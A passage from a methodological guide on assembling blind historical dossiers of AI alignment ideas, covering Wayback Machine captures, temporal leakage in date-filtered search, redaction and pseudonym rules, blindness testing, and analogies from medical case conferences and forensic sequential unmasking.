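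The 2014 paper checks whether an archived image already existed in the same form when the page was captured, using the last-modified time reported by the original server. Suppose the page was captured at *T*₀, the image was captured at *T* and the image last changed at *L*. If *L* ≤ *T*₀ < *T*, the image already existed in that form, although the crawler fetched it after the page. If *T*₀ < *L* ≤ *T*, the image changed after the page was captured. When the server reported no *L* and the image comes from a later capture, the paper classes it as "probably violative", because the server had probably generated it on demand.

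A preparer can use a simpler test, because the aim is only to keep later material out. An image is safe if it was captured or last changed on or before the cutoff date. An image somewhat older than the page may look out of place, but it can't contain later information. The Wayback Machine's "About this capture" panel lists the capture dates of a page's parts, and a browser's developer tools show the last-changed time if the server supplied one. If an image fails the test, the preparer leaves it out and notes the omission.

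### Publishers that block the archive

In 2025 and 2026 many publishers began blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers, fearing that AI companies would take their articles from the archive without paying. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that 241 news sites in nine countries disallow at least one of the Archive's four crawlers. USA Today Co. owns 87% of those sites, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. By May 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 local US news outlets that limit the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

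The *New York Times* has blocked the Internet Archive's crawlers since late 2025. The *Guardian* has kept its home and topic pages in the Wayback Machine but restricted its articles. Reddit announced a block in August 2025. *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025) quotes a news report that the crawlers could no longer reach Reddit's posts, comments or profiles, only its home page.

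A block on new captures does little harm to a dossier with a 2020 cutoff, because the old captures already exist, but it leaves the preparer without a later capture to compare them with. Some sites have also taken their old captures out of public view. Techdirt cites the *Des Moines Register*, an Iowa newspaper whose addresses now show as excluded from the Wayback Machine.

Forums and AI labs don't seem to have blocked the Internet Archive's crawlers so far. The archive's summary of the dispute, last updated in June 2026, is about news publishers and doesn't mention LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or any AI lab's website. DW's *Digital memory at stake* (2026), which describes AI companies sending the archive tens of thousands of requests a second, doesn't mention them either. LessWrong also has little obvious reason to block crawlers over AI, since it publishes instructions for AI agents on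 how to read the site. This isn't proof, and a site's policy can change at any time, so the preparer should check whether each site's captures continue into recent months.

Press coverage and Reddit discussions are the sources likely to be missing from alignment dossiers. Their absence matters most for dossiers with cutoffs in 2025 or later, and for cases in which the public reaction was part of the story. Saving copies of the main pages now would help anyone who expects to build dossiers about current ideas.

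### What experts thought at the time

A proposal and its first experiments show what people could read, but not how informed readers reacted to the proposal. Three kinds of writing help show those reactions, and they also help the preparer find the other sources.

The best source for the years around 2020 is the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in April 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Most issues summarise several recent papers and posts, and many summaries end with a separate paragraph of opinion. Because each issue is dated, someone preparing a dossier can see what a well-read researcher thought of an idea within weeks of when it appeared. The newsletter became irregular and stopped in 2022.

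Yearly reviews cover more of the field. Each December from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks reviewed the field's output, organisation by organisation, to decide where to donate. Since 2023 a different group has published "shallow reviews", which list the active research agendas and, for many of them, who works on each and who has criticised it. A long post by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland on what everyone in technical alignment was doing partly covers 2022.

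In LessWrong's annual review, users vote on posts from a year or more earlier and write about how well they have aged. The review is excellent material for an outcome sheet, but including it in a packet would reveal the outcome unless the cutoff falls after the review.

Debate appears in comment threads and peer reviews. Some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews on OpenReview, usually with dates and the authors' replies. These reviewers had to give a score and reasons whether or not the paper interested them. Commenters choose what to comment on, so threads tend to over-represent people with strong views, and a lab's staff may stay out of discussions about its work.

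All these writings are biased towards ideas that someone thought worth discussing. The newsletter could have left out an idea because experts thought it was weak, or because Shah was busy that month. A single opinion is also weak evidence of what experts believed, given how little the researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed. If possible, a packet should contain at least two independent opinions. The preparer should include every opinion the search finds instead of choosing a balanced pair, because choosing requires a view on who was right.

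Readers are also tempted to defer to opinions. Putting the opinions in a separate folder at the back lets readers form a first view from the proposal and the experiments.

### Sources compared

| Source | What it preserves | How to get the text of the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts | Proposals and arguments, often half-formed | Public revisions if there are any, then a request to the site's team, then captures | Authors can edit without a visible trace |
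| Forum comments | Objections and replies, each with a date | Download the thread and keep what is no later than the cutoff | Some comments have changed or gone |
| GreaterWrong | The same posts in a simpler form, browsable by day | Wayback captures of its pages | The live site follows LessWrong's current text |
| arXiv papers | Every version, with its submission time | Latest version on or before the cutoff | Drafts may have circulated privately for months |
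| Lab blogs and plans | What a lab said publicly | Last capture before the cutoff, checked against the next one | Silent edits, moved pages, replaced charts |
| News and Reddit | Public reaction | Wayback captures | Blocked crawlers and excluded sites |
| Alignment Newsletter | One researcher's opinion within weeks | Dated issues | One person's choice of topics, 2018 to 2022 |
| Yearly reviews | The state of the field and its main disputes | The last review before the cutoff | Brief on each idea |
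| OpenReview | Reviewers' reasons and scores | Reviews and replies dated before the cutoff | Covers only some conferences |

### A search order for one packet

The newsletters and reviews come early in the search because they supply links, addresses and vocabulary from the time. For the invented case from the first section, the proposal to train one model to find mistakes in another's answers, with a cutoff of 30 June 2020, the search might go like this:

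1. Find the post or paper that first made the proposal, and note its date and the words it uses for the idea.
2. Read the newsletter issues from that date to the end of June 2020, and the review from December 2019. List every relevant link and every other name for the idea.
3. Follow the references in those documents back in time. Then look for later documents that cite them, using the list of mentions that LessWrong shows under many posts, and keep those from before the cutoff.
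4. Search the forums and arXiv for the terms collected so far. Take each post with its whole comment thread up to the cutoff.
5. For each paper, download the latest version from on or before 30 June.
6. For each lab page, recover the last capture before the cutoff and compare it with the next one.
7. Compare each forum post with an old capture, or with quotations in its comments, and mark the posts whose original wording remains unconfirmed.
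8. Stop when new documents mostly link to ones already on the list, or after a number of hours fixed in advance.

The preparer also keeps a log with a line for each document. An entry might read: "Lab blog post, published 14 February 2020. Capture of 3 June 2020; next capture 9 August, same text. One chart removed, date unknown. Found through the newsletter of 19 February." The preparer keeps the log with the outcome sheet until the reader has given a verdict, and the reader can then use it to check that the packet was fair.

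## How does later knowledge get into a packet, and how is it removed?

Someone who wants to know what people had written about an idea by June 2020 will probably start with a search engine's date filter. Google accepts `before:2020-07-01` in the search box, and DuckDuckGo lets users choose a date range. Both filters let a lot of later material through.

### An audit of date-filtered search

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 questions from Metaculus tournaments that resolved between 2021 and 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the team collected about 100 pages per question with the filter set to the day the question opened. Google supplied 38,879 pages, and DuckDuckGo supplied 34,454, for 389 of the questions.

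A language model that knew each question's answer scored every page from 0 to 4, based on the most revealing piece of later information it contained. The examples below come from the model's instructions and concern an invented question, with a cutoff in January 2021, about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant | A "Copyright 2024" notice |
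| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | A major clue, or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer itself | An official register shows that X ratified and that Y is not eligible to |

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The model's scores matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

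About a third of the pages from both Google and DuckDuckGo contained some later information. At least one page scored 3 or more for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Those percentages are for piles of about 100 pages, and a packet is much smaller. The team studied 93 questions more closely, all with at least one page that revealed the answer, and found an average of 4.8 pages per question that scored 3 or 4. Ten pages drawn at random from such a pile would include at least one of those about 40% of the time.

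The team used the same 93 questions, all from 2025, to measure how much the leaks helped a language model forecast. The model's average Brier score was 0.108 when it was given only the pages that scored 3 or 4, and 0.242 when it was given only the pages free of later information, which is hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misread some pages the same way when scoring them and when forecasting, since it did both.

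With more than 70 leak-free pages per question, the model forecast barely better than with no pages (0.244). Because this result comes from one model and an unusual set of questions, it is limited evidence against dossiers, which depend on leak-free documents being useful. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight newer models an archive of material from before the cutoff, and all eight forecast better with it.

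Searches with older cutoffs leaked more later information. Some appeared on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions that opened in 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because the older pages had had longer to change. Many alignment dossiers will have cutoffs before 2021, so their leakage is likely to be worse.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, dated copies of pages but did not test any remedy, so there is no measurement of how much leakage remains when a preparer uses Wayback Machine captures instead of live pages. Leakage should be far lower with captures, since the main text of a capture from before the cutoff can't contain later edits.

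### Where the leaks are on a forum post or a paper's page

The audit found four ways later information can get past a date filter, and each has a counterpart in the pages used for an alignment dossier.

The simplest way for later knowledge to get into a packet is through changes to a page after it was first published. For a question with a November 2021 cutoff, a date filter let through a database of North Korean missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but had since been updated to include launches through 2023. Authors edit forum posts too, and readers keep adding comments even if the post itself stays the same. The most informative comment under a 2019 post may be one from 2023 explaining why the idea didn't work. Vote totals also change, so a post that had 30 points after its first month may have 200 now because the idea caught on. Forums usually show highly voted comments first,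 so an objection that later proved right may have moved to the top of the thread.

Boxes of related content are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as part of the document. The main text of one 2016 article in the audit contained no later information, but a box beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. The equivalent on LessWrong is the list of later posts that link to the current one. A title in that list such as "Why our team stopped working on this" would reveal the outcome, as would a badge showing that the current post did well in the annual review.

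Tags can reveal later knowledge more subtly. LessWrong introduced them in 2020, and users have since applied them to older posts. A 2017 post about "optimization daemons" may now carry the tag "Inner Alignment", which shows the reader that the worry caught on and acquired a standard name. The arXiv page for *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) has links below the abstract to Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and several recommendation tools, any of which can show a reader how often later authors cited the paper.

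Dates can also be wrong. One page in the audit had a last-updated date in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. With papers, later knowledge usually gets in through a note about where the work appeared. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) was posted in June 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2026. If a packet with a summer 2025 cutoff named the conference, it would reveal that reviewers had accepted the paper. Authors can add a journal reference to an arXiv listing without submitting a new version, so even the listing for an old version needs checking.

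In the last type of leak, something missing reveals what happened later. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a detailed timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it. The scoring rules capped such clues at 3, since an omission is never quite proof. In alignment writing, the clue might be a post titled "Part 1 of 5" on an author's page with no Part 2, or a paper with four citations after six years. A preparer can't delete a gap, so the remedy is to leave out the whole list in which a reader would notice it.

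Paleka and colleagues describe a further problem, which affects preparers more than readers. They strongly suspect that today's search engines rank old pages using what people have cared about since, though nobody outside Google can see how the pages would otherwise have ranked. When they searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, a page about how the Electoral College works came up near the top, though hardly anyone would have connected it with that date before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. In a search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently. If they are right, a preparer could fill a packet with genuine old documents and still have chosen the ones that later events made famous. Dated newsletters and daily listings from the period are safer starting points because their order can't reflect what happened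 next.

### Frozen collections

A stricter alternative to filtering is to save the pages before the outcome occurs, as FutureSearch does for its pastcasting benchmarks. For the first edition, Bench to the Future, Wildman and colleagues saved the pages for each question when they created the question, and the forecasting systems under test could search only those copies.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year, with about 10,100 saved pages for each question. They call the first edition's 299 questions easy and correlated. The third edition has since grown to 2,386 questions, according to FutureSearch.

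The system that serves the saved pages works in five steps:

1. It runs the query on a live search engine.
2. It looks up each result among the saved pages and other archives.
3. It drops the results that have no saved copy.
4. A small language model writes new summaries from the saved text, because the live engine's summaries may describe a newer version.
5. It returns the results in the usual format.

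The text is safe, but the first step brings back the ranking problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, pages that later events made prominent can still rank high. Their own archive avoids this by ranking documents only by the words in them, using statistics from documents before the cutoff. For a cutoff of 1 July 2026, it contained about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. *FutureSim* (2026) also uses a saved collection of 7.36 million news articles, because its developers found faults in the date filter of Brave, another search engine.

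Nobody saved a fixed copy of the alignment forums in 2019 for building dossiers, so preparers of historical cases have to reconstruct what they can from existing captures. The finished packet is still a small, fixed collection. The reader gets a folder without a search box, and so never sees a live page or today's ranking.

### Who should do the redacting

The preparer knows the outcome, so they are a poor judge of what would reveal it. Two recent systems for testing AI forecasters show the difference this knowledge makes.

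*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter through which AI agents browse the live web. A language model checks each page before the agent sees it, and blocks the page if it has a date after the cutoff or reveals the answer. The filter must have the answer in order to recognise it. In a sample of 150 full pages, it blocked all 41 that it should have, but also 14 harmless ones, about a quarter of everything it blocked.

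One of the harmless pages that the filter treated as a leak was a list of predicted Oscar nominees, which the magazine *Variety* published two days before the announcement. The question was whether the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture, and the list correctly predicted that it would.

Chai and colleagues accept such losses because a missed leak defeats the exercise by letting the agent copy the answer, while a wrongly blocked page only slows the agent down. It can find similar evidence elsewhere, as it did for *Bugonia*. This reasoning is sound for an agent that can search the whole web, but a dossier's reader has only the folder. If the preparer removes the one comment that made a good objection, the reader can't find another.

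Removing documents because they point to the right answer also biases the packet toward the wrong one. In the invented case from the first section, a critical comment from spring 2020 might have predicted that the method would do no better than asking a model to check its own work. That comment should stay in the packet for the reader to weigh, because anyone could have seen it in June 2020, even though a preparer who knows the prediction came true will feel that it gives away the result.

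Wang and colleagues, by contrast, use a filter that is given the cutoff date and the page but not the question or the answer. It checks only whether the text was public by the cutoff date. In 302,561 reviews, it withheld 16% of the pages. When 3,087 pages were reviewed again with more computation, the second decision matched the first on 95.7% of them. The same model made both decisions, so this shows consistency more than accuracy.

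Agents using the filtered web scored at most 1.5 points higher than agents using the archive, which contained nothing from after the cutoff. On this scale, always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. The small gap is a better sign that the filter worked, because the gap should have been larger if a lot of later information had been getting through.

The best redactor for a dossier knows the cutoff date and nothing else about the case. This can be a colleague, or a language model instructed to flag anything no one could have written by that date. A model's training data may cover the case, so a person should check its flags. A preparer who has to work alone should set the rules before opening the documents and apply them by type of material, instead of judging whether each passage gives too much away.

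### What to delete, what to mask and what to leave

The preparer first tries to recover each document as it stood at the cutoff, since an original needs little redaction. What remains falls into a few types:

| Material | What it can reveal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from after the cutoff | Results and second thoughts | Delete |
| Vote totals | Later popularity | Delete from every document, and put comments in order of date |
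| Links from later posts, recommended reading | What followed | Delete |
| Review badges and tags | Later judgements and later names for the idea | Delete |
| Citation counts and links to citation tools | Later influence | Delete |
| Notes about publication after the cutoff | Acceptance by reviewers | Delete |
| Web addresses and file names | New titles, dates of later uploads | Replace with a document number |
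| Later updates inside the text | The author's change of mind | Recover the earlier text, or mask the update |
| Author names | Later careers | Replace with fixed pseudonyms |
| Mistakes, bad predictions, objections, corrections from before the cutoff | What people believed then | Keep |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because it is tempting to delete material that now looks foolish or irrelevant. Wang and colleagues set a good example by instructing their filter to keep tables, footnotes, disclaimers and corrections, and not to delete part of an article merely because it is off topic. A mention of a future year is not a leak in itself, because people make plans and forecasts. A 2019 post predicting that a method "will be standard by 2022" stays in, whether or not the prediction came true.

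If no earlier version of a changed document exists, the preparer must either mask the new part or drop the whole document. Wang and colleagues drop the page, because the text around a cut can still reveal what followed. They can do this because they have millions of other pages. Paleka and colleagues identify a problem that matters more in a small packet. Dropping an updated article also removes what it said before the update, which may have suggested the wrong outcome. Forecasters at the time had to deal with that misleading evidence, so a test that leaves it out will overstate a forecaster's skill.

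Suppose a 2019 post confidently predicted success, and a paragraph admitting failure was added later. Leaving the post out would remove the packet's best example of a persuasive mistake. The preparer should instead mask the added paragraph and any sentence elsewhere that refers to it, then read what is left as if for the first time. If the rest of the text has clearly been changed to fit the admission, the preparer must exclude the whole post.

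Each change gets a line in the preparer's log. For the invented case, a few entries might read:

- "Document 1, whole page. Deleted vote totals, tags and list of later links, as for all forum posts."
- "Document 1, first paragraph. Masked 38 words, an update that the author dated November 2021. No capture without it. Original wording attached."
- "Document 3, comments. Deleted 6 of 19, all from after 30 June 2020. Masked one sentence in an earlier comment, an addition that its author dated March 2022. Original wording attached."

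The reader needs the original wording to check the cuts after the verdict. If the redactor was unsure about a cut, the entry should also give the reason.

### Author names

Deciding whether to remove names is harder than deciding whether to remove votes or badges, because people at the time saw the names and could reasonably use them. A proposal deserves more attention if its author has the skill and the computers to carry it out. But a present-day reader also knows what those people did next. If someone who wrote an obscure 2018 post now leads a team working on the same method, a reader who recognizes the name can tell that the method survived.

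Peer review offers some evidence on whether removing names hides authorship. For *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who had written the anonymous papers. Depending on the conference, 74% to 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic were more likely to guess, but no more likely to be right.

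The figure includes reviewers who did not try, so it probably overstates how hard the authors were to identify. Old forum posts should also be easier to attribute than new conference papers, because the community is small, its regular writers have recognisable styles, and the reader may have seen the post before. The reader could also look the text up in seconds. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, surveyed reviewers at two conferences, and more than a third admitted to having searched online for a paper they were reviewing. A dossier's reader has agreed not to search and has less reason to do so than a curious reviewer, but the preparer can't enforce the agreement.

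Pseudonyms are still worth using, and they should stay the same throughout the packet so that the reader can tell that Author A, who wrote the proposal, is also the person answering Commenter C. A short description, such as "researcher at a large AI lab", can replace the affiliation while keeping the information about resources. References such as "my earlier post on X" need to be replaced too. After the verdict, the reader writes down who they think the authors were and at what point they guessed. A correct guess doesn't ruin a case, but it should be recorded next to the score.

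### Masking the results of a paper

Sometimes the best document about an idea is the paper that reports how the idea turned out. The dossier's compiler may be tempted to cut out the results and give the reader the rest.

In July 2026 a researcher posted an experiment on LessWrong that did something close to this with four recent alignment papers, to test whether language models could plan research. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into separate claims, kept the main one and removed the others. It then revised the abstract, introduction and appendix so they no longer mentioned the removed claims. Seven models read the shortened papers and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched experiments the authors had run.

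At that limit, the models together found all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed all involved a training technique that nothing in the visible claim suggested. Results varied more between papers than between models. A preparer who masks a paper may therefore produce a case that is nearly trivial or impossible, and may not be able to tell which without testing it on someone.

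A paper treated like this makes a poor packet for judging whether an idea will work, because its main claim is still stated as a finding, which tells the reader that the central experiment succeeded. Whoever rewrote the abstract had also read the whole paper, and so wrote with hindsight. The packet does suit a narrower exercise, in which the reader knows the first result and has to choose the next experiment. Even then, cutting text is better than rewriting it. For judging the idea itself, a proposal written before the results is far better, even if it is only a rough forum post.

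The experiment also checked whether any model already knew the papers, by showing each model the shortened text and asking whether it recognised the paper and could recall the missing experiments. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, reported that they knew one of the papers. A commenter pointed out that Haiku 4.5 could not have remembered that paper, because the model came out in October 2025, two months before the paper did. The author agreed that the check was unsound and that both reports were probably false.

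As another check, the author then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. None could name any author of the paper in question. But three models named four of the five authors of a different paper, probably because most of that team had written a well-known earlier one. A model may therefore recognise a team without remembering the paper's result. As a better method, the commenter suggested asking the model for as many details of the paper as it can give and comparing its answers with those of a model too old to have seen it.

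FutureSearch also found that models' self-reported training cutoffs were unreliable. When it asked three models about events with known dates, two had named cutoffs that were months away from where their knowledge ended, and the third never stated its cutoff. Better checks can also find contamination. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from their benchmark after confirming that it knew things from after the questions' starting date.

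People are also unreliable when asked whether something seems familiar. "What do you remember happening to this idea?" is a better question than "Do you recognise this?" because the preparer can compare the answer with the outcome sheet. Someone who can name the follow-up can't be the reader, but someone who remembers only the general topic probably still can.

### When the redaction gives the answer away

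Readers can still see that a masked passage was hidden, even though they can't read it. Authors rarely return to an old post to report that nothing happened, so a blacked-out paragraph at the top suggests that something happened after the post was written.

The size of this effect depends on how often masks go with each outcome. Suppose that half the ideas in a series of dossiers succeeded. Suppose also that the preparer had to mask an update in 60% of the packets about failures but only 20% of those about successes, because authors more often return to admit a mistake. A reader who sees a mask can then work out the chance of success without reading a word of the argument:

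(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

Seeing a mask lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of success from 50% to 25%, and seeing none raises it to about 67%. If masks were equally common after successes and failures, they would reveal nothing about the outcome.

The preparer usually can't make masks equally frequent across packets, but can avoid showing them to the reader. The simplest way is to remove the update, close the gap, and state at the front of every packet, even those without cuts, that passages may have been removed without a mark. The details of each cut stay in the log for later use. Closing the gap works when the update is a separate paragraph. In the middle of an argument the join would show, so a visible mask is better there than invented connecting words.

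Other traces need the same care:

- If only one author has a pseudonym, the reader will wonder who is so famous. Either every name goes or none does.
- If the preparer withholds Document 4, the remaining documents need new numbers.
- A reply that begins "I think you're right that this kills the proposal" reveals most of a deleted comment. If the reply is from before the cutoff, the comment it answers must be too, and the preparer should restore it. If the reply is later, it should have gone as well.
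- A thread of 40 comments that stops in mid-argument on the cutoff date looks odd but is harmless, provided every thread in the packet stops on the same day.

### Testing whether the packet is blind

No set of rules removes all later knowledge from a packet. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes another AI forecasting system, states that cutoff filters reduce the risk of leakage but cannot eliminate it. The practical check is to have a second person try to work out the outcome from any later knowledge left in the packet. The person who tests whether the case is too easy can do this, as long as they don't know the outcome and won't be the reader.

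The difficulty is that a tester may guess the outcome correctly for a good reason. If the documents contain a strong objection and the idea later failed because of it, a correct guess shows good judgement, not leakage. The test therefore has to separate what the tester learned from the arguments from what they picked up elsewhere. It can be done in three rounds:

1. The tester first gets only the shell of the packet. This shows the kind of each document, its length, the number of comments and the position of any masks, but none of the text. The tester gives a probability that the idea succeeded, and says what suggested it.
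2. The tester then reads the whole packet looking for dates. They name the latest date on which they think anyone wrote any part of it, and copy out the sentence that made them think so.
3. Finally the tester gives a new probability of success and marks the passages that moved it most.

In the first round, the tester should have no basis for predicting the outcome. Paleka and colleagues report a similar check on forecasting questions that a language model had written from news articles. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly because the questions contained shortcuts. A tester who can predict outcomes from such shortcuts is not using the evidence that the exercise is meant to test.

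A single correct guess from a shell is weak evidence that the shell reveals the outcome, since with two equally likely outcomes a guess is right half the time. A series of packets gives better evidence, because a tester who was only guessing would get 10 or more out of 12 right about 2% of the time. If most of the ideas failed, the fair comparison is with someone who always guesses failure. For a single packet, the tester's reasons are more useful than the guess, because the preparer can fix a specific problem such as "There's a mask at the top of the original proposal."

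The second round, in which a tester guesses the packet's date, finds ordinary leaks. If the cutoff is 30 June 2020, a guess of "spring or summer 2020" is no sign of a leak. A tester who guesses 2022 can usually quote the sentence that gave the date away, perhaps a comment using a term that did not exist in 2020 or a footnote citing a later paper. A guess that is too early does no harm.

In the third round, the preparer checks the marked passages against the log. If each is an argument or a result from before the cutoff, the packet passes, even if the tester is now confident and right. The case may be too easy, but the tester's answer didn't come from leaked later knowledge. Any passage whose original wording the preparer never confirmed is worth rechecking.

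A preparer can also check the reader's verdict for signs of later knowledge. To find out whether Claude Opus 5 had learned the outcomes of its questions during training, FutureSearch examined the model's biggest successes. It checked that every important source predated the question, and that a sample of the model's searches used no terms that became relevant only later. It also counted near-certain forecasts, since a forecaster who knows the answers should make unusually many of them. Similarly, if a reader is 97% sure but can't point to a document that justifies that confidence, or describes a 2017 proposal in words that nobody used until 2019, some later knowledge has probably reached them, from the packet or from memory.

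A packet that fails the test needs repair and then a new tester, because the first one now knows where to look. If the leak is in a passage the case needs, the preparer can try moving the cutoff past the date of the leak, so that the packet can legitimately include the information. That works only if informed people still disagreed about the idea at the later date, and if they didn't, the case isn't usable.

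## How does a partner choose the cases and settle their outcomes?

The preparer has to know how an idea turned out, but the reader must not know, so one person can't do both jobs for the same case. Hospitals have divided the roles in a teaching exercise this way for more than a century, and some forensic scientists want crime laboratories to divide work on evidence the same way. Both have run into problems that a preparer will also face.

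### The physician and the pathologist

In a clinicopathological conference at Massachusetts General Hospital, a guest physician tries to diagnose a real patient using only the medical history and early test results. A member of the pathology department then presents the confirmed diagnosis and the evidence for it. The hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* traces the exercise to the physician Walter Cannon, who had a roommate at Harvard Law School and admired the school's method of teaching from cases.

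According to the Russell Museum's *A Better Way to Teach Medicine* (2025), the physician Richard Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright began holding a conference every Thursday in 1910 on patients who had died, ending with the autopsy results. Medical students gave their diagnoses before the expert did, and the hospital later published the whole discussion, including the mistakes. When one student asked whether Cabot had considered rheumatic pneumonia, Cabot answered, "That's a good idea: I never thought of it," and the autopsy showed that the student was right.

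A dossier works in much the same way, and the rule about the students is worth copying. Two people who read the same packet should each commit to a verdict before hearing the other's.

The patient write-up is a weaker part of the model. The case descriptions in *AI Consilium* (2026), which tested AI systems on the published cases, had a median length of 1,036 words. Whoever condenses a patient's file that much has to choose which symptoms to mention, and may already know the diagnosis. A dossier avoids this problem by using whole documents.

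Another weakness is that the editor of the series, always a pathologist at the hospital, picks cases for how much they can teach. *AI Consilium* warns that the published cases are unusually difficult, so results on them don't carry over to routine practice.

By 2002, better scans and laboratory tests had made puzzling diagnoses rarer, and a new editor, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases in which the expert knows the diagnosis and has to plan the treatment. Anyone who wants a blind test now has to separate these from the diagnostic cases. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) began with 326 cases and dropped 23 because they were mainly about treatment. A preparer should likewise keep packets for judging whether an idea will work apart from those that reveal a first result and are for deciding what to do next.

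The hospital can usually settle the answer through pathology, which no preparer can do. The collection behind *AI Consilium* started with 310 recent cases and dropped only ten, some because they had no definitive diagnosis and the rest because they were too long for the models. A much larger share of alignment ideas will have no clear answer.

### The case manager

DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or mixed with other people's, so an analyst has to judge which genetic markers are really there. An analyst who has seen the suspect's profile may find the suspect's markers in an ambiguous result. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed dividing the work between two people. A *case manager* knows everything about the case and decides what to test. The analyst interprets the sample without knowing the suspect's profile or irrelevant facts, such as whether the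 suspect confessed.

The analyst first records which markers are present, how many people contributed, and how likely the test is to have missed something. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and updates the record. The laboratory calculates how many people in the population would fit the remaining markers. The analyst compares the suspect's profile with the evidence only after these steps.

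Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this left examiners too free to revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's profile. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, requires examiners to record their confidence as well, and limits later changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete anything from it. If an examiner wants to change a judgement they had called certain, a second examiner who has not seen the suspect's profile might have to review it.

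A preparer can use the same procedure within a packet by holding back the folder of experts' opinions until the reader has written down a first view of the proposal and the experiments, with a level of confidence. The reader may then add to the first view but not delete from it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later form of the method, in which experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material. In a dossier, the experimental results would therefore come early and a lab's enthusiastic announcement late.

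Showing evidence before context does not always keep the context from changing a reader's conclusions. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants had to determine the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in deaths from a single gunshot. Some saw the autopsy findings first, but changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances when they learned them, so the order made little difference. The outcome of a research idea is at least as powerful a piece of context, so the reader can't see it until the verdict is final.

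It is uncertain how much good any of this does in forensic laboratories. In a published reply to Krane and colleagues, the biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how common the bias was among DNA analysts, so nobody would know whether the reform had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, checked the eight studies that the team had cited as evidence from other forensic fields. Several had tested students, and another, of 180 mental health experts, had found no significant bias.

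*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports the best-known figure, that fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That figure appears to come from a study of only six examiners.

The argument for dividing the work is stronger for dossiers than for DNA analysis, because an analyst who knows about a confession can still reach the right conclusion for good reasons, but a reader who already knows the outcome can't predict it.

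### Handing over the packet

Krane and colleagues worried that case managers would let information slip to analysts by accident, and suggested an "information firewall" between them. Two colleagues who share an office need one more than a laboratory does. The preparer may say only that a case is "a fun one", and the reader will start looking for a twist. These rules remove most of the opportunities:

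- From the choice of the case until the verdict, the two do not discuss it. That includes how hard it is, how long it took to prepare and whether the preparer likes it.
- The preparer writes no summary, headings or notes in the margin. Each packet has the same cover note, in which only the cutoff date and the number of documents change.
- The reader asks questions in writing. The preparer answers if a page is missing or illegible, and otherwise replies, "Please use what is in the packet."
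- The preparer stays out of the room while the reader works.
- The preparer delivers several packets at once, in random order, so that the timing gives no hint.
- Every packet asks the same questions.

The last rule matters because the preparer's wording can reveal part of the outcome, even in a neutral question. In the invented case from the first section, the student chose the comparison with self-checking from the documents. If the preparer had asked "Will it beat self-checking by the end of 2022?", the student would have learned from the question that this comparison turned out to matter. A preparer can instead ask every reader whether a published follow-up will show the method beating the obvious simpler alternative, and let the reader name that alternative.

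### Sampling from a fixed list

The cases that first come to mind for a dossier are famous ones, which the reader probably knows already. People remember them because the ideas succeeded or failed spectacularly. Most research ideas do neither. Someone may try one for a month and move on, or nobody tries it. A reader who practises only on famous cases gets no practice at recognising ideas that will come to little.

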